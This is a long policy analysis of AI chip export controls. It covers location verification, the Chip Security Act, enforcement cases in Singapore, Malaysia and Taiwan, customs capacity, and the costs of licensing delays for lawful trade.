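Suppose a landmark in Singapore sends a query to a server in southern Malaysia and gets a reply after 10 milliseconds. Signing the message and passing it through network equipment probably took most of that time, but the server must still be within 1,000 km. Hong Kong is about 2,600 km from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. The response time therefore rules out Hong Kong and the Chinese mainland, but it doesn't show which building the server is in.

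Delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is. A smuggler cannot make a chip in Shenzhen seem close to Singapore by relaying its messages, because the messages still have to travel both ways. A chip that is where its owner says it is may look too far away on a congested network, but the landmark can repeat the test and use the fastest reply. A strict limit should allow for signals that travel through the air or newer kinds of fibre at nearly 300,000 km a second, which raises the maximum distance for a one-millisecond round trip to 150 km.

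Burga's proposal on rebuilding.tech puts the accuracy at tens to hundreds of miles. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China but may not be enough near a border. Hanoi, for example, is less than 200 km from China, so a landmark there would need a reply within two milliseconds at most to rule out China. A chip that took three milliseconds to sign its reply would fail the check even if it were right beside the landmark.

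The method would have suited the $120 million order. It would also have exposed dummy servers, which have no key and so cannot answer. But it can't detect a sale from one Malaysian company to another, or a data centre that rents its chips to a customer in Shanghai. For the same reason, it would add little to the controls on H200s sold lawfully to China, where the main worry is which Chinese organisation uses them.

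### Silent chips, stolen keys and privacy

The easiest way to defeat location verification is to disconnect the chip. Burga accepts this but argues that a lack of response is itself a warning, since legally held chips would keep responding. However, some of those chips would break. If 5 percent of 100,000 chips fail in a year and smugglers take another 1,000, investigators have 6,000 unresponsive chips to check, of which only one in six was smuggled. They could start with chips that stopped responding together, because a smuggler tends to unplug whole servers at once, while failures are usually scattered. Some data centres keep their machines off the internet for security, and these would need inspections instead.

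A more ambitious smuggler could extract the secret key from a chip and keep a small device with a copy of the key in Malaysia to answer the location checks. Burga thinks this would be very difficult for thousands of chips, since each has its own key, and perhaps possible only with a government's help. China's government might well want to help with chips bound for China. The difficulty also depends on how well the maker protects the keys. A design flaw that made keys easy to copy would undermine the checks for every chip of that model.

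Location checks also create a security risk for data-centre operators, who have to install or activate software that answers an outside server. Any such software may contain a flaw that an attacker can use. Operators may also fear that a government able to check a chip's location will later want to switch the chip off. This fear has some basis, because Burga also suggests chips that lose performance when their operating licence expires. Measuring a chip's reply does not require the ability to switch it off, so a law could allow location checks and ban remote shutdown.

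Burga calls the method "fully" privacy preserving, and the CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, also argues that it would not enable surveillance. The method protects what the chip is calculating, since the landmark receives no data about it. It protects the owner's business information less well, because whoever runs the landmarks could learn roughly where a company keeps its chips and when it adds more. One solution is to let the owner or the chipmaker collect the replies and tell BIS only whether each chip has passed.

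How ready the technology is remains in dispute. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said that NVIDIA representatives had told him the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview with *MIT Technology Review*, adds that they never put this in writing and that NVIDIA did not respond to requests for confirmation. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports that other companies have backed the bill in a letter, and that the tracking could use either special hardware or software on existing chips.

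Both sides could be right. Engineers can fairly easily make a chip answer a ping, but that does not show how well the system would work with millions of chips and people trying to cheat it. A convincing trial would test chips at known locations in many countries, let outside experts attack the system, and report how many unmoved chips failed the check and how many moved chips passed. Neither Foster's account nor Burga's accuracy estimate gives those figures.

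### Better terms for more secure chips

BIS could encourage chipmakers to add location checks by making exports easier for chips that have them. Burga proposes that BIS certify each chip model once instead of reviewing every shipment. The maker would have to show that it and BIS could regularly confirm, for example every month, that the chip had not entered a forbidden country, or that the chip could become much less useful for forbidden purposes, or both. Either feature would also have to be costly to remove or show when someone had tampered with it. The maker would pay for the tests, report any successful attack and lose the certificate if the protection turned out to be weak.

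Burga expected location checks to be available first. The draft rule would accept them after 60 days, but it would not accept chips that slow down in the wrong place until ten months had passed. Selling chips in fixed sets that a buyer cannot easily combine into a larger cluster might take longer to develop. For this reason Burga preferred an incentive to a general requirement, although the proposal accepts that BIS could reasonably require location checks on every exported chip.

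This approach has precedents. Since 2016 BIS has let companies send sensitive data abroad without a licence if they encrypt it to a set standard, and the large American cloud companies now advertise services that meet it. The AI Diffusion Rule also required data centres seeking "national" validated end-user status to be able to verify that their chips had stayed in the approved country, and BIS named signal delay as one possible method.

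That status almost certainly no longer exists, and neither does the small-order exception that Burga wanted to attach the new certificate to. The licences that BIS now requires for Malaysia, Singapore and the other three diversion-risk countries could take their place. BIS could promise a faster decision for chips with a working location check, or approve a sale on condition that the buyer regularly proves the chips are not in China, as CNAS suggested in 2025. A buyer that stopped providing proof would get no more chips.

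Such a condition works only while the buyer wants more chips. A front company that plans to make one large purchase and then disappear has no reason to care about the next licence. Burga would therefore keep a low limit on a new firm's purchases of uncertified chips, and would not use security features to justify any sales to China or Russia.

### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

Congress may soon require some kind of check. On 9 December 2026 the Chip Security Act was part of the House's final version of the annual defence bill but was not yet law. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that day that Congress was on track to pass the defence bill within days. The US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December, leaves its bill number blank.

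Several earlier votes are easy to mistake for passage:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 15 May 2025 | Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in the House |
| 26 March 2026 | The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it |
| 20 May 2026 | The Senate passed a different bill, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act |
| By mid-October 2026 | The full House had passed an earlier version of the defence bill, and a Senate committee had approved its own |
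| 3 December 2026 | Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add three chip bills to the defence bill |
| 8 December 2026 | The House produced its final text |

The bill history in wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act* records the committee's approval as a 42 to 0 vote, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote. The bill history lists no vote by the full House on the separate bill.

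The Stop Stealing our Chips Act, the bill to reward informants that CNAS supported, passed the Senate by unanimous consent and was then waiting in the House, according to wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) is the source for the October stage of the defence bill. In November the Chip Security Act was still a candidate for the Senate version, so the earlier House vote does not show that the House had approved it. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes Scott's agreement as the last that the bills' supporters needed. The other two bills are the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class NVIDIA chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment.

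The Chip Security Act might not require chips to report their location. *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (House Rules Committee, 2025) would let the Commerce Secretary choose among regular audits at the buyer's site, regular certifications by an American company that controls the chips, location checks by ping, and other mechanisms. An amendment from the following month (House Rules Committee, 2025) was stricter and required a mechanism that "permits location verification". The version that the committee approved in March 2026 went back to allowing a choice of mechanisms. The wording in the defence bill may differ again.

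If the Secretary accepted certifications alone, BIS would again depend on a company's word, and the Supermicro-linked case gives some reason to want more. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the committee's version calls for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random, so a buyer could prepare for each one. Rehman has no legal training and did not research the bill deeply, but the sampling formula supports the objection, because it gives the right answer only if the owner cannot predict which chips inspectors will ask to see.

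The committee's version gives the Secretary up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Even then, it applies only "to the maximum extent practicable" and with techniques that were feasible when the act became law. If Congress keeps this wording and the president signs the bill in December 2026, exporters might not have to comply until December 2027. The industry association's doubts about feasibility could then become a dispute over what the law requires. A successful public trial before enactment would make it much harder for a chipmaker to argue that location checks were not feasible when the act became law.

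## What the countries along the route can enforce

BIS might learn from a location check that a server has left Malaysia, but its agents cannot search a Malaysian warehouse or hold a crate at a Malaysian port. American law requires a licence for any step that takes the server to China, whoever owns it by then. But local customs officers, police and courts decide what happens to the server abroad, and they apply their own country's law, so stopping a shipment usually requires a local officer with grounds under that law to open the crate. BIS can ask to visit the buyer, blacklist it or refuse its next licence, and American prosecutors can charge the people involved and wait for them to travel.

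### Which powers allies have

CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* compares American export powers in early 2025 with those of the European Union, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China. The table summarises its findings on the allies.

| Power | American version | What the allies have |
|---|---|---|
| Control a type of goods | Commerce Control List | Generally the same power, even for goods outside international agreements |
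| Control sales to a named buyer | Entity List | Narrower lists in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan; only sanctions in the EU |
| Control goods by their use | Covers weapons and the making of advanced chips in China | Weapons and military uses only, with the EU a possible exception |
| Control help given by citizens | Covers support for advanced chipmaking in China | Weapons of mass destruction only |
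| Control foreign-made goods | Foreign direct product rule | No meaningful equivalent |
| Control advanced chips for all of China | In force since 2022 | None, with Taiwan a partial exception |

Allies can control AI chips as a type of goods without waiting for the Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international agreement on goods with both civilian and military uses. Adding an item to its control list requires the consent of every member, including Russia, and can take three years. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan both restricted chipmaking equipment under existing laws, and Japan's dated from 1949.

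Allies have much weaker controls on particular companies. Japan's list of restricted buyers covers only those involved with weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses, and the study found no ally that had publicly restricted Chinese AI or chip firms by name. A front company on the American Entity List may therefore be an ordinary customer under the law of the country where it buys.

An ally's controls also tend to stop at its border. When Japan required licences for exports of certain chemicals to South Korea in 2019, Japanese firms moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries. A server maker could likewise avoid a Taiwanese export control by assembling its machines elsewhere. The American rule on foreign-made products would still apply to those machines, but Taiwanese officials would have no authority over them.

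CSIS concludes that allies do less than the United States partly because they lack legal powers, but that enforcement capacity and political will also matter. The Dutch and Japanese controls support this. Both governments announced plans in March 2023, but Japan's controls did not take effect until July and the Dutch ones until September. Chinese companies used the delay to stockpile. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, mostly from those two countries, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022.

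### Singapore prosecutes the lie

The study does not cover Singapore or Malaysia, where several of the best-known schemes ran. Singapore "does not enforce unilateral export controls imposed by other countries", according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). It does act against companies that use fraud to get around those controls.

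Singaporean prosecutors therefore have to show that someone lied. A buyer who deceives a server maker about the end user may be guilty of fraud by false representation, which carries up to 20 years in prison, twice the maximum that Hsu faced in the United States. But a buyer who tells the seller the truth and then sends the servers to China might break American law without committing any offence in Singapore.

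Between February 2025 and July 2026, Singapore charged four people and four companies with offences that included fraud over server purchases. Three of the people were the men it had arrested over servers worth $390 million. Prosecutors later added money-laundering charges (Hsiao 2026, *Singapore files additional fraud and money laundering charges in Nvidia-linked server case*).

Singapore has difficulty proving that someone lied about a server's destination, because it has to find out where the server went. In February 2025, its police and customs began investigating Megaspeed and other companies over suspected false declarations. The servers had passed through Singapore to Malaysia without entering the Singaporean market. The police wanted to know whether someone had then sent them elsewhere, but the records that could show this were in other countries.

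Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says that Supermicro, whose records the police wanted, cooperated only to a limited extent. Singaporean officials asked the American authorities in July 2025 to secure the company's cooperation and repeated the request several times from September, but by November 2026 they had received only limited information. In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence to show that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed an offence over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for providing inaccurate information about her role, barred her from returning to Singapore and gave back her passport, and she left the same day. The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues, but none of the six has been in Singapore since it began.

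The two governments were also slow to share information. The U.S. Department of Justice dates the American inquiry into Megaspeed to 2024, while Singapore says it learned of American interest in the company only on 24 June 2025, the day BIS inspected it. For about four months, both had been investigating the company without a joint plan. American officials may have feared a leak, and their account of the delay could differ from Singapore's. Even so, neither government could complete the case alone, because Singapore had the suspect's passport and the United States had jurisdiction over the supplier.

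### Malaysia requires notice, and Taiwan charges exporters

In July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry announced that exports, transshipment and transit of high-performance American AI chips would need a permit under the country's own Strategic Trade Act. If chips are not on Malaysia's control list, exporters must still notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance when they know or reasonably suspect that the chips will be misused.

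A smuggler who declares servers as computer parts will not give the required notice. But a customs officer who opens the crate can now hold it under Malaysian law without proving that anyone lied to the seller. Malaysian records could also give the Singaporean police the information they lacked, if the two governments shared them. The measure covers only chips that leave or pass through Malaysia.

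Taiwan has gone furthest in prosecuting the export itself. On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in the port city of Keelung charged nine people with illegally exporting AI servers to China, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026), an Associated Press report. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) puts the number at eight. The defendants include two former Supermicro employees and an NVIDIA manager whom prosecutors call the "key figure" in releasing the chips. Some defendants allegedly created fake websites and set up a company in Japan. Prosecutors are seeking the maximum sentence of five years for four defendants.

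The servers contained NVIDIA's B300 chips. Prosecutors say that the group tried to send 130 of them to China:

| Route | Servers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Through Indonesia | 50 | Reached China |
| Directly from Taiwan | 16 | Reached China |
| Through Japan and Hong Kong | 8 | Reached China |
| Failed attempt | 56 | Still in Taiwan |

At eight chips per server, nearly 600 chips got through and about 450 did not. The direct shipments are the most awkward for Taiwan, because they went from its own port to China without passing through another country's customs. The new American licence requirement, which covers Indonesia and four other countries, might have exposed the largest route, but it does not cover Japan.

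Company checks did not stop the sales either. According to the prosecutors, staff had to visit any customer buying more than eight high-end servers. The eight that went through Japan were just within that limit, which may be a coincidence. Visits would have helped with the larger orders only if the people responsible for them were honest.

Supermicro said that its cooperation with the Taiwanese authorities led to the arrests of its two former employees. If so, the company gave Taiwan the kind of help that Singapore says it did not get. The results may also differ because the defendants in the Taiwanese case worked for firms in Taiwan and prosecutors there could charge them with the export rather than with lying. Still, the two cases suggest that a supplier's records can matter more than an extra scanner at the port.

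### Why customs officers look at imports

Harithas argues that threats rest on a mistaken view of why customs services miss smuggled chips. Governments built these services to collect tariffs and protect domestic producers, so their officers mainly examine imports. Exports bring in money, and a port that delays them may lose business to a neighbour. Customs services will put their own country's development ahead of American aims for AI.

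Singapore's prime minister said that most of the chips companies record as sales to Singapore are transshipped, according to CNA's *Singapore prepared to facilitate US checks on how advanced chips are deployed* (2026). Checking those chips would take up Singaporean officers' time, though few people in Singapore will use them.

Officers also get little practice. Even in Germany, the EU's largest exporter, authorities bring fewer than 100 criminal cases over export controls each year. Harithas thinks prosecutors and judges are inexperienced too. In poorer countries, customs services may also lack modern scanners, software to investigate a company's ownership, and staff who can tell an AI server from an ordinary one. He therefore attributes many failures to a lack of resources and wants the United States to provide some of them.

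His figures on pay point to a risk of bribery. A customs inspector earns an average of $6,635 a year in Cambodia, $9,336 in Malaysia and $28,979 in Singapore. At the CSIS price of $40,000, one H100 is worth six years' pay for the Cambodian inspector and more than four for the Malaysian, so a smuggler with a crate of chips could easily offer either of them a year's salary. A better scanner does not help if the officer who reads it has taken a bribe, although sending the image to a second officer elsewhere might.

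### Regional units and shared data

Harithas proposes a regional unit of two to four American specialists and customs officers seconded from partner countries. Port officers could ask the unit for advice about a suspicious shipment straight away, and the unit would also send out its own warnings. Its members would need security clearances, and someone would have to remove secret details from intelligence before ordinary officers could use it.

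A unit like this might have brought together the American and Singaporean inquiries into Megaspeed months earlier. It would also need few staff, though not a negligible number for an agency as small as BIS. Placing four BIS specialists in each of four regions would take 16 people, nearly two thirds of the 25 enforcement officials BIS has abroad.

Harithas models his unit on a Dutch customs team that enforces export controls and sanctions. The Dutch team can demand information from manufacturers, traders and brokers, enter their premises and carry out criminal investigations. Harithas describes the American members of his unit as advisers, so the unit would have these powers only if the host governments granted them. If local law gives officers no grounds to hold a shipment, advice that it looks suspicious is of limited use to them.

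The unit would work alongside new software for customs services, which could:

- score each shipment for risk, based on past evasion at that port
- trace where goods came from and pick out odd routes or combinations of cargo
- follow ships that make unexpected stops
- read shipping documents and find discrepancies between them
- watch for sudden changes in a freight forwarder's behaviour
- collect anonymous reports from port staff
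- check the parties against current sanctions lists.

Pooling records from several ports seems the most useful of Harithas's suggestions. Twenty servers may arrive at one port, and "computer parts" of the same weight may leave another for Hong Kong three weeks later. Neither record looks suspicious alone. Pooling would also keep partner countries from depending entirely on BIS to notice local methods.

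Risk scoring is less promising at first, because the software has to learn from past cases and there are few of them. It would learn mainly from smugglers whom officers caught, so a scheme whose clean papers and well-known carrier get it past officers could also get a low score. Random inspections of low-scoring shipments would help correct this.

### The American threat

BIS took a harsher approach in November 2026. In the rule that introduced licences for the five countries, BIS says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and consider several penalties for them:

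- restrictions on what they sell to the United States
- new licence requirements for the advanced chips they buy
- a lower status in the American export control system
- blacklisting and temporary export bans for the foreign companies and people involved.

Unlike software, these penalties could change a government's priorities. A port may lose business by delaying exports, but import restrictions create a penalty for failing to delay them. The threat of restrictions also gives a trade minister an argument against local companies that object to more checks.

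However, the rule's summary contains no test for "tolerating" evasion, so a government cannot easily tell how many prosecutions or inspections would be enough. Singapore had charged eight people and companies before BIS named it a high-risk country. The summary explains how the Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list but not how a country can get off it. A government may even decide it is safer not to investigate, since each case it makes public is evidence of evasion on its territory.

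The bargain was clearer in December 2024, when BIS extended its rules to high-bandwidth memory sold from South Korea. CSIS notes that South Korea might gain an exemption by adopting equivalent controls, so it had a reason to act and a specific step to take.

A small trading country that tightens its controls because of an American threat may then face a Chinese one. In 2022 China's ambassador to the Netherlands warned that closer alignment with American controls would "not be without consequences", and in October 2024 China issued a regulation providing for its own version of the Entity List. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, also sees a tension between the new rule and the United States' aim of getting Southeast Asian countries to adopt its technology.

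### What moved Singapore

Singapore's response is the closest thing to a test of the threat so far. In less than two weeks its public position became noticeably more cooperative:

- On 12 November the Ministry of Home Affairs stated that Singapore did not enforce other countries' unilateral controls and complained about the lack of American help.
- On 12 and 13 November Singapore's digital minister visited Washington, where the two governments discussed Megaspeed and agreed to keep talking, according to Garekar (2026), in *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*.
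- On 16 November the Commerce Department announced the new rule. Two Singaporean ministries replied within hours that they were studying it and exploring "trusted access" for Singaporean companies.
- By 18 November the prime minister had offered to help the United States check how companies in Singapore used AI chips, as Tham (2026), in *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, reports. The two governments had also agreed to follow up on access to American technology, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026).
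- By 24 November they were working on a mechanism to help enforce the American controls, according to The Star's *Singapore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (2026).

The timing suggests that the rule sped things up. It cannot have been the only cause, since the talks in Washington came first, Singapore had started its own investigation 21 months earlier, and its police had already worked with BIS on the Megaspeed inspection. The Megaspeed scandal also gave both governments a reason to act. By 24 November, the United States had also blacklisted Megaspeed and six related firms, according to the *Straits Times* report *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (Wong, 2026).

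Besides making threats, Washington could offer Singapore continued access to American chips, which Singapore wanted for its companies. An offer to facilitate checks is only a first step. The mechanism will matter more if it gives BIS regular access to companies and Singapore the supplier records it has asked for.

A BIS official credited the 2022 policy on blocked inspections with improving Chinese cooperation, which is earlier evidence that pressure can work. The policy was easy to obey because it set a deadline and required one particular act. It would be harder to set a similar deadline for a government to stop tolerating evasion.

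The case for helping these countries rests less on results, since Harithas cites no country where training or software led customs officers to find more smuggled chips. The Singaporean inquiry shows that withholding help can do harm, but the police there were asking for a supplier's records, not training. *Clearer US chip rules sought* (The Star, 2026) reports that companies in Malaysia also need guidance and support with the American licensing rules. BIS could provide both at little cost.

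Whether threats or help would work better on a country along the route probably depends on why its enforcement fails. Threats can persuade a capable government to give exports more attention, but a customs service that cannot recognise a server needs training first. Neither threats nor training will do much about a bribed officer unless the government is willing to prosecute him.

### What a certification scheme would need

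A scheme of certified sellers and approved carriers would need backing in local law, because a BIS certificate has no force in a Malaysian court unless Malaysia recognises it. The legal powers of allied governments described in the CSIS study suit this kind of scheme better than a blacklist. A government that cannot blacklist a buyer may still be able to require a permit for every AI server that leaves the country, and could give permits only to certified sellers who use approved carriers. It would not have to name Chinese companies or wait for BIS to identify a front company.

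Export law would cover only part of the route. A sale from one company in Kuala Lumpur to another is not an export from Malaysia, so the government would also have to require chip sellers to hold a domestic licence. Otherwise an uncertified reseller could buy from a certified one and avoid scrutiny until the servers reached the port.

Singapore could take part without directly enforcing American controls. If it required a truthful digital waybill for every AI server, including those in transit, anyone who named a false end user would be lying to Singaporean customs. Prosecutors would need delivery records from the next country to prove the lie. The governments would have to agree in advance who could request those records, how quickly the other side must answer, and which commercial details it could withhold.

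Inspections need a similar agreement. The BIS check on Megaspeed in June 2025 was voluntary. A partner government could make consent to later visits a condition of certification, so a seller that turned an inspector away would lose its permit under local law. The government could also let BIS officers accompany its own inspectors without giving a foreign agency search powers.

The partners would have to start at about the same time. If Malaysia required certificates in March and Thailand only in September, smugglers would have six months to move their orders, as Chinese buyers of Dutch and Japanese equipment did in 2023. Governments would also want something in return for the extra work. The United States could offer faster licences for chips sold through certified firms, which would give Singapore some of the trusted access it seeks and other countries a reason to join.

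## Costs to lawful trade and the case against wider controls

Exporters now wait much longer for BIS's licensing decisions than they did in 2023, so faster licences would be a valuable reward for certified firms. Preventive controls make honest buyers and sellers bear these delays and the cost of the checks. Critics add that some buyers will turn to China's own chipmakers instead.

### How long exporters wait

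American law gives BIS 90 days to decide a license application or refer it to the president. In fiscal year 2023, according to Marine Link, BIS took 38 days on average and denied 2 percent of 37,943 applications. In its latest annual report, BIS says it took an average of 62 days to process roughly 30,500 applications in 2025, about the same as in 2024. It considers this expeditious given that year's 43-day government shutdown.

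Exporters describe much longer waits. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* reports on a survey of 31 companies in early 2026, about two thirds of them in the semiconductor industry. More than half put their average wait above 180 days, and only 22 percent said it was within the legal limit. The US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that trade with China, surveyed 31 firms that July. Two thirds had applications pending for at least three months, and 31 percent for one to two years (Zheng 2026, *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*).

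BIS and the exporters could both be right, because an average for processed applications leaves out those still waiting. If BIS decides 90 of 100 applications in 40 days each and leaves the other ten undecided for a year, its average for that year is 40 days. The surveys probably overstate the wait. Industry associations distributed the CSIS questionnaire, and companies with a grievance had more reason to fill it in. Both surveys also lean towards trade with China. In the CSIS survey, firms that named China as a main market reported a median wait of 210 days, compared with 135 days for the others, which numbered only seven.

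Licences for chips going to allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to a Semiconductor Industry Association figure in Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. This may be a better guide to licensing times for AI chip sales outside China. A Malaysian buyer who needs a licence under the November 2026 rule might therefore expect to wait two to five months.

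Other governments are often faster. The UK government's *Strategic export controls commentary* reports that in early 2026 officials closed 66 percent of standard applications within 20 working days and 92 percent within 60 working days (about 12 weeks). British officials handle a different mix of goods and countries, so BIS might not be able to match their speed.

Staff losses explain some of the delay. A letter to BIS published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) says the Commerce Department has lost about a fifth of its staff. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) also mentions high turnover. BIS officials blamed unpredictable budgets for their lack of a long-term staffing plan, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025).

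But several companies in the CSIS survey said applications for China seemed to sit at the last stage of review until BIS's leaders decided on a policy. More licensing officers would not shorten that wait.

### Who pays for the checks

A licence requirement works like a tax that rises the longer BIS takes to decide. Suppose a Malaysian start-up orders 20 AI servers, whose chips cost $6.4 million at the CSIS price. If newer models will make the servers obsolete four years after the order, each day of waiting costs the start-up about $4,400 of the chips' value. A wait of 62 days, BIS's average, costs it about $270,000, or 4 percent of the chips' price, and a wait of 135 days costs about $590,000, or 9 percent.

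An American cloud company that puts the same servers in a Malaysian data centre avoids this cost. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), the November rule exempts such companies as long as they file monthly reports. The exemption saves BIS a lot of work, but it gives American firms an advantage over honest local rivals.

According to Transport Topics, BIS approved 85 percent of licence applications in fiscal year 2023 and denied 2 percent. The remaining 13 percent or so had other outcomes, such as being returned without a decision. Nobody has published how many of the unsuccessful applicants were honest. Most may have been, because even a fairly accurate check rejects more honest firms than dishonest ones when smugglers are rare, as in the example of 1,000 applicants for certification.

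The cost of compliance falls most heavily on small resellers, because looking into a customer's ownership takes about as much work for one server as for 20. Suppose the search and some legal advice cost $4,000, and the reseller earns 5 percent of the price of the chips, or $16,000 per server. The check then takes a quarter of the profit on an order of one server, but just over 1 percent on an order of 20.

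The available surveys provide little information about small firms. In the CSIS survey, 94 percent of respondents had more than 500 employees, and the same share had full-time compliance staff. Even so, several had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials to find out what had happened to their applications. A reseller with ten employees is unlikely to have that option.

Free advice has also become harder to get. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) describes a Commerce Department that emphasises enforcement and talks less to industry. BIS has reportedly stopped most meetings of the committees through which companies used to comment on its rules, and Zheng found that half of the firms felt a moderate or severe effect. BIS also postponed its yearly conference, where exporters could put questions to officials.

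The suspended Affiliates Rule would add to this work. It makes clear which owners count, but sellers would have to trace ownership for far more customers. In the business council's survey, 85 percent of companies expected a moderate or severe impact if the rule returned. Axios' *How a wonky Commerce rule could disrupt AI companies* (2025) quotes an executive at Exiger, which sells software for checking supply chains, who said the rule gave companies necessary clarity. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist for technology firms, told Axios that companies could end up "chasing ownership records" when the government wanted them to speed up work on AI. Both have a commercial interest in the rule.

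If these costs drive small resellers out of the trade, buyers will have fewer sellers to choose from and may pay more. Universities and start-ups would probably suffer most, since a large server maker has little reason to compete for an order of one or two machines. Having fewer sellers to audit would help BIS enforce the controls, but each remaining seller would handle more chips. The Supermicro-linked case suggests how much damage people inside a large seller could do.

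### Lost sales and Chinese suppliers

American exporters lose revenue when customers will not wait for an export license to be approved. In the CSIS survey, 54 percent of companies said they had lost business or contracts because of licensing delays, and 62 percent said the delays had damaged relationships with existing customers. Of the companies that disclosed the value of their delayed exports, 76 percent put it above $10 million. One company reported $6.5 billion, which CSIS treats as an extreme outlier.

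The business council reports that 73 percent of companies had lost sales to Chinese competitors because of delays, and that for 82 percent, the items awaiting a licence had comparable alternatives from suppliers outside the United States. Imran Khalid emphasizes the second figure in *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026), a commentary for Foreign Policy In Focus. He argues that when a licence is delayed and the Chinese customer can buy the same part elsewhere, the American company loses the sale but China still gets the technology.

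That argument is sound when the alternative is as good, but the survey is weak evidence of how often this happens. The council's percentages for lost sales and alternative suppliers all match whole numbers of companies out of 11, so the 82 percent probably represents nine companies. Khalid treats this share of companies as four out of five applications. The companies also decided what counted as comparable, and their products ranged from energy to healthcare. Khalid himself advises readers to treat the council's numbers as a complaint rather than a neutral audit.

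Neither survey measured Chinese chipmakers' share of the AI chip market, so neither shows how many buyers have switched to them. Smuggling is better evidence. Buyers went to smugglers for H100s, and CNAS found few notable models trained on Chinese chips, so in 2024, at least, many buyers did not think a Chinese chip was a good substitute. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) attributes the demand to American chips' better performance, larger supply and more mature software.

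Chinese supply matters especially for the new controls outside China. A Malaysian company tired of waiting for NVIDIA's chips can turn to a Chinese supplier only if that supplier has chips to spare after serving customers at home, which may become more likely as Chinese production grows. The Chinese share of sales in countries such as Malaysia and Brazil would be a better test of whether controls push buyers to Chinese suppliers than the share inside China. Buyers in those countries are freer to choose, whereas Beijing also decides which American chips to let into China.

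Khalid's other evidence concerns chipmaking equipment. Samsung and SK Hynix, two South Korean memory makers, had validated end-user status for American equipment in their Chinese factories. The United States revoked that status in 2025, and the companies then had to apply for annual licences. By August 2026 they were reportedly testing tools from a Chinese manufacturer, though neither had decided to use them on a large scale. The example suggests that approved buyers look for other suppliers when they cannot rely on their approval to last, though it does not show that buyers of AI chips will do the same.

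### The argument for selling more

In *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership*, published in December 2025, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argued that the United States should restrict far fewer sales. Its proposal would bar American companies from selling any chips to organisations that threaten national security, such as those on the Entity List or the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies. Other Chinese companies could order a new chip after a fixed wait of perhaps six or 12 months. ITIF opposes a general requirement for location checks, which it says would put off customers in friendly countries, but would let officials ask for them as a condition of a licence for firms in countries of concern.

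ITIF bases its case on economies of scale. A new chip is expensive to design, and a company that sells more chips can spread that cost over more units and spend more on the next design. If NVIDIA sells to China, it gets revenue that would otherwise go to Chinese rivals. ITIF argues that a ban gives those rivals a large protected market in which to grow until they can compete abroad.

The argument is weaker when chips are scarce. If NVIDIA can sell every chip it makes to customers elsewhere, a ban on sales to China costs it little revenue, and lifting the ban mostly changes who gets the chips. ITIF also does not estimate how much research the extra sales would pay for or how far they would set back Chinese chipmakers.

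The plan would reduce smuggling, since most Chinese companies could order directly from the maker. Smugglers would still have two groups of customers, the listed organisations and anyone unwilling to wait for the newest chips. BIS would have to rely on lists to keep chips from the listed organisations, which can buy through front companies that are not listed. Open sales inside China could make this easier, because a front company there would no longer have to claim that the chips were for a data centre in a country such as Malaysia.

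### The cost of leaving chips unguarded

CNAS reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It argues that smuggling has probably been large enough to significantly undermine the American effort to restrict China's access to advanced AI. It estimates that the profits from three reported smuggling cases in 2024 exceeded BIS's annual enforcement budget.

CNAS's case is strongest when applied to the costs that lawful firms already bear. NVIDIA loses sales to China whether or not smugglers succeed. If they do, the United States bears the economic cost of the restriction without getting the security it wanted, and honest companies lose business to dishonest ones. A small increase in enforcement spending could protect the security benefit of a restriction that costs far more in lost sales.

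CNAS does not put a value on the security lost with each diverted chip, and exporters do not measure how much security delaying their sales protects, so the two sides' losses cannot be compared directly. A 135-day wait for buyers in Malaysia will be acceptable to someone who believes that computing power will soon decide a military contest, but perhaps not to someone who expects China to have good chips of its own within a few years.

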